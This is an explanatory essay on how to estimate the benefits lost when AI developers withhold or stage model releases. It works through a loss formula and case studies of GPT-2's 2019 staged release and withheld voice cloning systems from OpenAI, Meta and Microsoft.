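# Weighing the benefits lost when an AI lab withholds or stages a model release

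## What a withheld or staged release is, and what can be lost

After training a model, an AI developer must decide who may use it and when. Developers make most commercial models generally available once testing ends, but they sometimes withhold a model, release it in stages, or limit it to selected users. They usually do this because they fear misuse. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws can help intruders as well as the people who fix those flaws. But during the delay, people who would have used the model for work, study, research or defending their own networks go without it. A developer could estimate this loss, at least roughly, and weigh it against the harm that the delay prevents.

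Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development.

### Withholding, staged release and restricted access

Withholding means that a developer has a working model but does not let outsiders use it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, calls such a system "fully closed" and puts it at one end of a scale with six levels of access. In the most extreme case, nobody outside the developer knows that the model exists. The other five levels, from least to most open, are staged release, hosted access, API access (which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model), downloadable systems and fully open systems.

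In a staged release, the developer releases a model in steps and watches for harm between them. Each step can be a larger version of the model, as when OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019. Each step can also add users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, describes staging as release to progressively larger groups. A step can also add new ways to use the model, as when OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 only through its own interface and added API access seven months later.

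The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, explained in a 2024 report that the interval between stages leaves time for safety research and for the risks of one stage to appear before access widens. The interval has no standard length. Solid research on social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years, by Solaiman's estimate, so a developer is unlikely to learn much from a very short stage.

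Restricted access means that only chosen organisations or people may use the model. It can be one step in a staged release or a permanent arrangement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, in June 2026 Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, a version of the same model without the strict biology and cybersecurity safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations. Researchers call the general technique structured access. The developer offers the model through an interface that it controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises how this lets the developer enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. Approved users can still give others some access by sharing their passwords or screens.

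Whether a developer can reverse a release depends on where the model runs. A developer can switch off a hosted model, which runs on servers it owns or rents. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 three days after launch, when the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic had to disable the model for every customer that day to comply. Fortune (2026) reported that access was back worldwide by 1 July.

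A developer cannot reliably withdraw or fix a model once its weights are published. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model, alter it and pass it on. A hosting site can take its copy down, which stops many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that determined people will find another copy, and that the developer cannot make anyone install a fix. Staging a release does not always preserve the developer's choice over whether to publish the weights. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days.

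A developer that wrongly opens a hosted model can end the misuse by closing access, though it cannot undo the damage already done. If it wrongly publishes the weights, the misuse can go on for as long as the model remains useful. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of release decisions, represents this difference as a one-time loss that applies to published weights and is set to zero for hosted access in the baseline. The distinction is sound, though the paper's figures are illustrative assumptions.

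### What counts as forgone benefit

Forgone benefit is the value people would have got from the model during the delay, beyond what the best available alternative gave them. It is easy to confuse with several other quantities.

One possible loss is the developer's revenue. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. That sacrifice is real, but it falls on the company rather than on users. Philipson, Sun and colleagues, economists who study slow drug approval, divide the cost of delay into extra research spending, the producer's lost profit and the consumers' lost surplus. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, reported that releasing the combination therapy against HIV a year earlier would have added $4 billion to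 the manufacturer's profits, about a fifth of what the year was worth to patients. Lost revenue can also overstate the loss to users. If a customer subscribes to a rival's model instead, the first developer loses the whole fee, while the customer loses only the difference in quality between the two models.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Even if that is right, it describes the total value of AI, the difference between a world with AI and a world without it. Only a small part of that value is at stake when one developer holds back one model for a few months while earlier models keep running. The NTIA similarly counted only the "marginal" risks and benefits of published weights, meaning those beyond what closed models and other technologies already bring.

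Some benefits are delayed rather than lost. A firm that planned to translate its archive in March but does it in July gets the same translation and loses four months' use of it. Discounting can estimate that loss. At a yearly rate r, a benefit worth $100 that comes t years late is worth 100 × e^(−rt) today. At 5% a year, a four-month wait reduces its value by about $1.65; at the 35% that Commey assumes for illustration, by about $11. Other uses lapse altogether. A student whose exam was in May gets nothing from a tutor that becomes available in July. An estimate should count the full value of lapsed uses, but only the value lost by waiting for postponed ones.

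### The size of the loss

A simple formula holds these pieces together:

L = D × N × (v − v0) × (1 − s)

L is the forgone benefit, and D is the length of the delay in months. N is the number of people who would have used the model, v is its monthly value to each of them, and v0 is the monthly value of their next-best alternative, the model or method they use while the withheld one is unavailable. The last term, s, is the share of those people who can use the model anyway through restricted access. Both values are net of price, so v − v0 is a difference in consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users minus what they pay for it.

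Suppose a developer holds a model back for 4 months, 10 million people would have used it, it would have been worth $5 a month more to each than the alternative, and restricted access serves 10% of them. The loss is 4 × 10 million × $5 × 0.9, or $180 million. If the alternative is as good as the withheld model, v − v0 is zero and so is the loss, however long the delay and however many the users. Other changes to the example move the answer a good deal:

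| Change to the example | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 10 million × $5 × 0.9 | $180 million |
| The model is worth only $1 a month more than the alternative | 4 × 10 million × $1 × 0.9 | $36 million |
| A rival releases an equally good model after two months | 2 × 10 million × $5 × 0.9 | $90 million |
| The tenth who have access would have drawn half of the total value | 4 × 10 million × $5 × 0.5 | $100 million |
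| The alternative is equally good | 4 × 10 million × $0 × 0.9 | $0 |

The fourth row matters in practice because developers tend to give restricted access to the organisations with the most pressing use for the model. A head count then overstates the benefits everyone else loses from the delay, so s should be a share of value.

The hardest term to estimate is v − v0. Test scores do not measure it. Fable 5 scored 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, against 45.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available during the suspension, but nobody can tell from these scores what the better model was worth to an accountant in a month. The NTIA observed that most research examines models already released, which gives a baseline but cannot measure the next model's effects in advance. The agency was writing about models with published weights, but the same problem applies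 to any model the public has not yet tried.

The formula also leaves out people who benefit from the model without using it. If a volunteer uses the model to repair widely used software, everyone who runs that software benefits. Commey builds on this point to argue that restriction can delay defenders more than attackers, because well-funded attackers may steal a comparable model or buy access through intermediaries while poorly funded defenders wait. Whether this happens depends on how fast each group finds a substitute and how many casual wrongdoers an open release would equip.

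Even a rough estimate of the benefits can change the release decision. Commey ran the model at 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the AI under the developer's control was the best policy in 31.5% of cases where the benefits of wider release were in the lowest quarter of their range, and in 6.5% of cases where they were in the highest quarter. These shares are not probabilities, and they shift with the ranges the analyst picks, but they suggest that a developer who ignores the benefits could choose the wrong policy.

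### Two errors, one of them hard to see

A developer can err by releasing a model it should have held (a wrongful release) or by holding a model it should have released (a wrongful delay).

Writers on drug regulation have long worried that officials attend to the harm from allowing bad drugs but not the harm from delaying good ones. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page by critics of the US Food and Drug Administration, makes the case with a two-by-two table of whether a drug is beneficial or harmful and whether the agency allows it. When the agency allows a harmful drug, the victims can be identified, and reporters can interview their parents. When it delays a beneficial one, patients who would have recovered usually never find out, and neither do their doctors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, also critical of the agency, asks how many people died yesterday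 for lack of a new drug if it will start saving lives tomorrow.

Officials respond to what they will get blamed for. Henry Miller led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. He was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

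These sources are partisan, and an anecdote about one supervisor cannot establish how often the agency errs. The point about visibility still holds, because it concerns which mistakes people notice, not which are more common or do more damage. It is less clear how well the point applies to AI.

Victims of a wrongful release are somewhat harder to identify than victims of a bad drug. A hospital whose records are stolen knows about the theft, but it may not know whether the intruder used a model, or which one. The critics also argue that a wrongful drug approval tends to be corrected, because complaints accumulate until somebody withdraws the drug. A hosted model can be withdrawn in the same way, but published weights cannot be recalled.

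The incentives also differ, because an AI company earns revenue from a release, whereas an FDA reviewer earns nothing from an approval. In Commey's model, a private laboratory maximises its profit minus the part of the harm it bears itself. This calculation leaves out the users' surplus and may leave out most of the harm, so a company could be too cautious about releasing a model at one time and too willing at another.

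The people who lose out from a delay are sometimes visible, because they can point to what they lack. AIDS patients organised and pressured the FDA. Customers who had Fable 5 for three days in June 2026 and then lost it knew what they were missing. Amodei writes of a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later, though he was waiting for a discovery, not for permission to use one. Hardly anyone can point to what they lack when a model has never left the laboratory.

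Drug lag is how much later a medicine reaches patients than it did in another country, or than it could have. Once patients have the medicine, researchers can observe its effects and estimate what patients lost by waiting. They can use the same method for a model that a developer first held back and then released.

### Four questions for a release document

Developers usually publish a document, such as a blog post, technical report or risk assessment, when they hold a model back. Readers can use four questions to judge how far the document accounts for the benefits lost through delay.

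1. Did the developer name the benefits of release? A list of uses is enough.
2. Did it count the people affected? This calls for at least a rough N, and some idea of how many of them restricted access would serve.
3. Did it value the loss? Money is one unit; hours of work or years of life would do as well, provided that the figure is net of the next-best alternative.
4. Did it compare the loss with the harm avoided?

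The last question concerns only the harm that the delay itself prevents. Misuse that would happen anyway, with another company's model or with the same model four months later, does not count in favour of waiting. In the example, the delay costs $180 million. If it removes a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $20 billion disaster, it prevents $200 million of expected harm and is worth its cost. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the delay prevents $100 million of expected harm, and on money alone the developer should release the model.

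## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 is long obsolete, but its release is still a useful case because the whole sequence is on record. OpenAI withheld the full model in February 2019, published it in November, and explained its decisions in writing at each step.

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for several paragraphs, though it sometimes repeated itself or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

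### From refusal to full release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would release only a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withhold the full model, the dataset and the training code. It feared that people would use large models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it expected the delay to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion.

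In the February post, OpenAI did not mention stages and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May, it adopted both staged release and private sharing of the larger versions with partners in AI and security.

| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI said about the step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Researchers can experiment with it, while the full model carries too much risk of misuse |
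| May | 355 million | The risk is substantially lower than with the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | The full model should follow in a few months, unless partners' findings or misuse change the plan |
| November | 1.5 billion | The full model is only slightly more convincing than the last one, and there is no strong evidence of misuse |

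(OpenAI at first gave the two smaller sizes as 117 and 345 million.)

By November the safety case for waiting had weakened because other developers had released larger language models since August. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". Part of the final delay therefore served as a demonstration, and a full account of its drawbacks would include whatever benefits users lost in those weeks.

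### What OpenAI checked between steps

OpenAI published a technical report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, with the August release and revised it in November. Most of the evidence in the report and the accompanying posts concerns misuse.

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed the generated text. In results OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the samples to imitate how a disinformation team would work, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. In November, OpenAI reported a second Cornell survey, in which the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of ten for credibility, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The gain from the 774-million version to the full model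 was 0.19 points, less than a third of the previous gain, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model.

The same numbers are also evidence about the benefits lost by withholding the full model, although OpenAI did not use them that way. If readers could hardly tell the two largest versions apart, a novelist or game designer who already had the 774-million version probably gained little from the full one. The best alternative to each withheld version was the next smaller one, and by autumn the two were close in quality.

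Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on selected texts) and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. This showed that extremists could misuse the model, but not that any had. OpenAI watched for actual misuse and found people discussing spam and phishing, but no instances of either. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

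OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output. In August it had estimated that a working detector would need a rate of at least 99.9%, so detection alone would not make the release safe.

In August, three months before it published the November findings, OpenAI wrote that staged release combined with private sharing was "likely to be a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". The evidence for that is thin, even with the November findings. OpenAI saw no misuse of the smaller versions, but nobody can tell whether people would have misused the full model if it had come out in February.

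### Benefits named but never counted

The February announcement meets only the first part of the four-step test. It lists what systems like GPT-2 could help create, including "AI writing assistants", "more capable dialogue agents", translation between languages and better speech recognition. It also lists four misuses, which are misleading news, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam and phishing. It does not estimate how many people would have used the model or what they would lose by waiting, and it does not compare that loss with the harm avoided.

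The list also includes things the technology might do one day but GPT-2 could not do in 2019. OpenAI said the model's scores on tasks such as translation and summarising were "far from state-of-the-art". Anyone who needed a translation that spring already had something better, so the forgone benefit for that use was about zero. Most of the loss must have been in open-ended writing, in products built on it and in research.

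OpenAI came closest to weighing benefits in its May update, when it listed "the strength of demand for the models for beneficial purposes" among its reasons for releasing the 355-million-parameter model. It did not say how strong that demand was or how it had judged this. Even a count of downloads after each release would have given a rough idea of how many people were waiting for the next one.

In its technical report, OpenAI explained that the intervals between releases gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. The report only lists beneficial uses, such as help with prose, poetry and programming, and the analysis of biases in datasets. Four research organisations had private access to the full model and studied disinformation, extremism, bias and detection, but none studied what users would gain.

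By August 2019, there were early examples to study of what people did with each size of GPT-2 once they had it. A developer had built DeepTabNine, which completes programmers' code, on GPT-2, and Adam King had put the released versions on a website, Talk to Transformer, where anyone could try them.

OpenAI did not estimate how much harm the model would do either. A credibility score does not measure damage, so even a careful estimate of the benefits would have had no harm estimate to be compared with.

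Nick Cammarata, who worked on interpretability at OpenAI, was sad about "the tinkerers who could have built wonderful new applications or startups" with GPT-2, though he thought the company had acted responsibly so far.

### The replications

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019), a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that replicating the model would cost about $100,000. OpenAI had trained its previous model on eight graphics processors for a month. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed it would need 80 processors for a month. Renting ten servers at about $5,300 each would cost roughly $50,000, and he doubled that to allow for trial and error.

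Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, was one of the first to try to replicate GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that the work took around 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google supplied the main computing power free through a research programme. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to, but then changed his mind. In *Addendum* he explained that his copy was much worse than the original. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a long passage, its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was 109, against 8.6 for GPT-2. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but his training set-up differed in important ways.

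In August two master's students at Brown University succeeded in copying GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how the pair, who had no experience of language modelling, adapted the published code of Grover, a similar model, and rebuilt the dataset from links on Reddit. Google again covered the computing, which would have cost about $50,000. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most tests, and they published the weights. They argued that others could copy GPT-2 just as easily, and that large language models were the best available way to counter machine-written text.

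Anyone satisfied with the Brown copy waited about six months instead of nine, so the last three months or so of OpenAI's delay did little to hold users back or protect the public.

Before August, the cost of training a copy also limited how much any one organisation could lose, because a company that had the skills and expected to gain well over $100,000 from the model could train its own. Those who could not were the small organisations Howard worried about and the tinkerers Cammarata mentioned. Each probably lost a modest amount, but the total is unknown because nobody knows how many there were.

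The same price limited the harm that withholding could prevent. Howard thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign government, which could easily afford $100,000 for a disinformation campaign. Withholding the model would hardly have slowed such a government, though it would have done more to stop a spammer with a laptop. The policy mainly restricted people with little money, whether they meant well or badly. The case for it depended on which of those two groups would have done more with the model, and OpenAI had no figures on either.

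OpenAI's example influenced other developers for a while. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the team behind Grover had adopted staged releases of their own. Howard had expected a copy to take at least a couple of months, and it was six months before one became public.

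The students' dataset, OpenWebText, remained in use longer than the model. OpenAI had published only a sample of its own dataset, in May. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported close to 500,000 downloads of OpenWebText a month. That suggests lasting demand for something OpenAI had withheld, although one user can download a file many times, and demand in 2023 is poor evidence of what researchers wanted in 2019.

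### The dispute over openness

Howard found that academics in the field were mostly hostile. Many said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it for publicity. Howard accepted that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of an earlier model, but he thought it still mattered. He argued that showing something can be done is often the hardest step, and that the public had paid no attention to the risk until OpenAI demonstrated it. If he was right, OpenAI had already given imitators the most useful information by announcing the result.

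Hugh Zhang made the fullest case for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), published in the online magazine The Gradient, where he was an editor. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that restricting access is the only defence against destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know about them, as happened with edited photographs. He therefore wanted knowledge of GPT-2 to spread as widely as possible. He also thought that withholding the model would slow research, because researchers build on each other's published models and check surprising results by running the models.

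Zhang's argument about research has held up better than his argument about awareness. People don't need the weights to learn that machines can write plausible news, and they could already see this on a website running the smaller versions. He also judged that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough to misuse directly, which is hard to reconcile with Cornell's 72% figure.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). He argued that people rely far more on text than on photographs to tell each other what is happening, and that anyone who could easily generate varied, realistic comments could fake public support for a cause. He expected a copy of the model to appear within months and conceded that the governments and corporations with most to gain from abuse could build their own. His main point was that GPT-2 was a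 "good toy example" and that the field should work out its rules on cases like it before the stakes rose.

Ryan Calo, a professor at the University of Washington, also thought the decision made sense, according to Stanford CIS's *This AI is so good at writing*. OpenAI had thanked Calo for comments on a draft of its announcement, so he was not a complete outsider.

Zhang and Zelikman disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it thought GPT-2 was one. Zelikman would have supported a fixed delay if he had believed lawmakers would use the time. A fixed date would also have helped people who were waiting for the model, such as a small company deciding whether to keep waiting or build on something else.

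### How later writers saw it

Researchers were still divided in August, when MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some considered OpenAI's approach a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's report, wrote in 2023 that the release had sparked debate but that some still recommended staging releases.

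*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access to a model, so that auditors need not fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. The proposal was also meant to bring in a wider range of uses. OpenAI had arranged the GPT-2 partnerships itself, and all four were for research on risks.

Jack Clark, who helped write both the February announcement and the report, was more critical of the episode. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, recalled "wild-eyed technologists" making "very confident claims" about safety and policy. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, he compared the problem to trading in financial markets, where a person can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right. If a lab gets the timing wrong when it delays a release,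 users have to wait for the model while there is still little harm to prevent.

Replicating GPT-2 has since become much cheaper. In a January 2026 note that Willison reproduced, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that the original training run cost about $43,000, close to Howard's estimate before the allowance for trial and error. Karpathy could now train a slightly better model in three hours for about $73.

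Miles Brundage, another of the report's authors, went on to lead policy research at OpenAI. After leaving, he objected to the account of GPT-2's launch in a new OpenAI post on safety and accused the company of "rewriting history", as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*.

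## Voice cloning systems that were announced but held back

Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all announced voice cloning systems in 2023 and 2024 but held them back, and all three wrote about the risk of misuse. An impostor can clone someone's voice, phone their parents and ask for money. The same software can help someone who has lost their speech to a brain tumour sound like themselves again, using a clone of their old voice. Most people who wanted GPT-2 probably lost only a little when OpenAI withheld it, but voice cloning matters far more to a much smaller group.

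A cloning model first learns from recordings of many speakers how voices, accents and speaking styles differ, and then needs only a short sample of a new voice. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023), which introduced Microsoft's VALL-E, treats speech much as GPT-2 treated text. Software compresses a three-second recording into a string of codes. VALL-E uses those codes and the words it has to speak to predict which codes would come next if the same person kept talking. A decoder then turns the predicted codes into sound. The result keeps the speaker's emotion and even the acoustics of the room. OpenAI's Voice Engine instead starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until what remains sounds like the speaker reading the text, according to *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). Neither model needs retraining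 for each new speaker, so a clip from an old video can be enough to clone a voice.

### Voice Engine from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and released its functions in stages. It soon let the public hear preset voices based on recordings by professional actors, but withheld the ability to copy a voice from a new recording.

| Date | What OpenAI opened | To whom |
|---|---|---|
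| September 2023 | Preset voices in ChatGPT | ChatGPT users |
| November 2023 | Six preset voices through the API | Developers |
| Late 2023 | Cloning from a 15-second recording | A small group of partners |
| December 2025 | "Broader access" to cloning, with newer models | Eligible customers |
| By October 2026 | New voices made from a written description | All API customers |

OpenAI made the partners' tests public on 29 March 2024 in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, where it said it was choosing to "preview but not widely release this technology at this time". It named five uses that partners were already testing. Age of Learning, an education company, produced voice-overs and spoken replies for children and people who cannot read. HeyGen translated videos while keeping the speaker's own voice, so a French speaker's English had a French accent. Dimagi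 gave community health workers spoken feedback in Swahili and in Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. Livox, which makes communication apps for people who cannot speak, offered them less robotic-sounding voices. Doctors at Lifespan, a non-profit health system, used audio from a school project video to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a vascular brain tumour.

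Only some of these uses depended on cloning. A child learning to read needs a clear voice rather than a particular person's, and OpenAI already sold preset voices. Livox's users would gain from a bigger library of voices, no matter whose they were. HeyGen's customers and Lifespan's patient needed a copy of one specific voice, so they would lose the most if OpenAI withheld cloning.

BGR, citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI had planned to open Voice Engine more widely on 7 March, to 100 developers whose apps provided a "social benefit" or used the technology in "innovative and responsible" ways. It had also set prices. To choose developers on those grounds, OpenAI would have had to compare how much good their apps did, which is part of estimating forgone benefit. It instead postponed the launch and announced the preview without opening sign-ups.

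OpenAI wrote that any broad release of such technology should come with two safeguards. One was a check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and the other was a "no-go voice list" to block copies of prominent people. It also encouraged four wider steps:

- phasing out voice as a way to identify bank customers
- exploring policies to protect people's voices
- teaching the public what AI can fake
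- developing better ways to trace where audio came from

OpenAI could build the two safeguards itself, but the wider steps depended largely on banks, lawmakers and other companies. OpenAI set no date or threshold for any of them, so a hospital could not tell from the announcement whether to wait six months for Voice Engine or buy something else.

The partners also had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. Livox could therefore offer its users a choice of voices, but could not let them copy their own voices from old recordings.

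In its follow-up of 7 June 2024, OpenAI explained the technology and repeated the four steps but reported no progress on them. Voice Engine was "not widely available yet". OpenAI also extended the policy to GPT-4o, a newer model that could produce speech directly, by restricting it to preset voices.

OpenAI never released Voice Engine's cloning widely under that name, and newer models now provide it. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to Custom Voices and presented them as a way for organisations to speak to customers in a "unique brand voice". The post did not mention patients. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced custom voices for its newest speech model too.

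OpenAI still limits cloning from a recording to eligible customers, who must apply through its sales team, according to its 2026 instructions for developers. Each organisation can create at most 20 such voices. The owner of the voice must also record a set sentence of consent, and the request fails if they depart from the script. Someone who has already lost their speech cannot do this, so unless OpenAI makes exceptions, the patient it featured in 2024 would not get through the procedure today.

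OpenAI will shut down tts-1 and tts-1-hd, its oldest text-to-speech models, along with their preset voices, on 6 January 2027. Its 2023 text-to-speech API ran on Voice Engine, so these are probably the last public products built on it. *OpenAI silences familiar voices* (Snell, 2026) describes the effect on Listen Later, a service that reads saved articles aloud and has many visually impaired users. Some customers have listened to the same voice for years. Snell, who used an OpenAI voice for an audio newsletter, found a very good replacement from the start-up ElevenLabs within a week, though it costs dollars a month instead of pennies. Snell worries about listeners who will miss a stranger's voice. A patient's own voice probably means much more to the patient, and a sound-quality score will not measure that.

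### Voicebox, VALL-E and VALL-E 2

Meta was the first of the three to say plainly that it was withholding a cloning system because of the risk of misuse. Meta AI's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), published in June, describes a model trained on more than 50,000 hours of audiobooks in six languages. Voicebox learned to fill in missing stretches of speech from the surrounding sound and the transcript, so it could copy a voice from a two-second sample, replace a misspoken word or remove a barking dog from a recording. Meta hoped that future projects would give speech to people who cannot speak and let people who share no language talk to each other in their own voices.

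Meta withheld Voicebox's model and code but published a research paper, audio samples and a description of a classifier for detecting the system's output. Publishing the paper narrowed the restriction, because a well-funded laboratory could use it to try to rebuild the system, though a patient or a small charity could not.

Meta's comparisons of Voicebox with earlier systems give some idea of the gap between the withheld model and its alternatives. When carrying a voice from one language into another, Voicebox got 5.2% of words wrong, against 10.9% for YourTTS, an older model that anyone could download. Its score for similarity to the original speaker was 0.481, against 0.335 for YourTTS. In English, Voicebox got 1.9% of words wrong, against 5.9% for VALL-E. The improvement over YourTTS would be easy to hear, but some users may have found the older model good enough.

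Microsoft introduced VALL-E in January 2023 with a paper and a page of samples. The first version sometimes got stuck in a loop when a sentence repeated a word. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes a model that takes account of the audio codes it has already repeated when it picks the next one. The model also handles codes in groups, which shortens the sequence and speeds up generation.

Microsoft called the result the first to reach "human parity". Its *VALL-E Family* page uses the phrase to mean that the model's speech scored better than real recordings on word errors, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. Microsoft notes that this holds only for two collections of test recordings, and that the likeness depends on the length and quality of the sample and on background noise. A patient whose only recording is a noisy family video might therefore get a much poorer copy.

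In December 2025, Microsoft still did not plan to build VALL-E 2 into a product or let the public use it. The model's ethics statement lists the risks of spoofing voice identification and impersonating a particular speaker. For real-world use, it recommends a procedure for getting the speaker's approval and a model that detects synthetic speech. Microsoft published the same list of uses and risks for the whole VALL-E family, so it did not reconsider the benefits when the technology improved.

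### The four-step test

All three companies named benefits, and none went further.

| Announcement | Main benefits named | Nearest thing to a count or value |
|---|---|---|
| VALL-E and VALL-E 2 | Education, entertainment, journalism, accessibility, translation | Scores against earlier systems and real recordings |
| Voicebox, June 2023 | Speech for people who cannot speak, translation, audio editing, game characters | Scores against earlier systems |
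| Voice Engine, March 2024 | Reading help, translation, health work, speech for non-verbal people, restored voices | Five partners and one patient |
| Voice Engine, June 2024 | Reading web pages aloud with preset voices | None |

OpenAI's March announcement is the best of these because it described what its partners had already built, including who needed a cloned voice and why. But OpenAI did not say how many children, health workers or patients the partners had reached, how many more people would have used the model after a wide release, or what those people used in the meantime. None of the companies estimated how much fraud their decision would prevent. Without these figures, they could not have compared the benefits lost with the fraud prevented, even roughly.

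Microsoft's list also puts uses of very different value side by side, with "accessibility features" between self-authored content and telephone menus. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just made an AI voice generator so convincing it's too dangerous* reports that Microsoft saw VALL-E 2 as a way to produce speech for people with aphasia or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). People with ALS gradually lose control of the muscles used in speaking, but most can still choose their words and type them. Aphasia impairs language itself, so a cloned voice helps only if the person has some other way to put a sentence together.

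### What it would take to count the patients

An estimate for patients would start with the number of people who lose their speech each year and should exclude those who recover, cannot compose messages, or have no usable recording. N in the loss formula is the number of remaining patients who would want a cloned voice.

OpenAI wrote of patients with "sudden or degenerative" conditions, and their next-best alternative to Voice Engine depends on which kind they have. Someone with a degenerative disease often has time for voice banking, which means recording their speech so that software can imitate it later. Apple's Personal Voice, announced in 2023, did this on a phone from about 15 minutes of reading aloud. Voice Engine would have helped a patient who had banked their voice only as far as it improved on that copy. Patients who lose their speech to a stroke or an injury get no warning. They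 can speak through a device with a stock voice, but to get their own voice back they need a model that works from whatever recordings already exist. A 15-second model must therefore mostly benefit these patients and people whose disease progressed faster than they expected.

The value of the better voice is again the hardest number to estimate. Lifespan's case is useful evidence that doctors can clone a voice from a school video, but OpenAI did not report how much the patient used the clone, whether she talked to more people or whether she preferred it to a stock voice. A trial could give patients who use speech devices a stock voice for one period and a cloned voice for another, in random order, and record how much they talk. A survey could ask what they would give up to keep the clone.

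The estimated loss depends heavily on how much patients value a cloned voice, as a made-up example shows. If 1,000 patients went without one for the 32 months between the preview in March 2024 and December 2026, and it was worth $50 a month more to each of them than the alternative, they lost $1.6 million. At $1,000 a month, they lost $32 million. Neither monthly value is implausible for something as personal as a voice, and a developer could have narrowed the range by asking a few dozen patients.

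### How much fraud involves a cloned voice

The best-known official figures come from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime for the FBI. Its report for 2025 was the first to count complaints that mention AI. According to PPC Land, there were 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all losses reported that year. The FBI publishes each year's figures after the year ends, so there is no full figure for 2026 yet.

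Most of the $893 million has no clear link to voice cloning. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, and its methods include fake videos, celebrity voices and written messages. Only distress scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in an emergency, depend on cloned voices. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams, less than 1% of the AI total.

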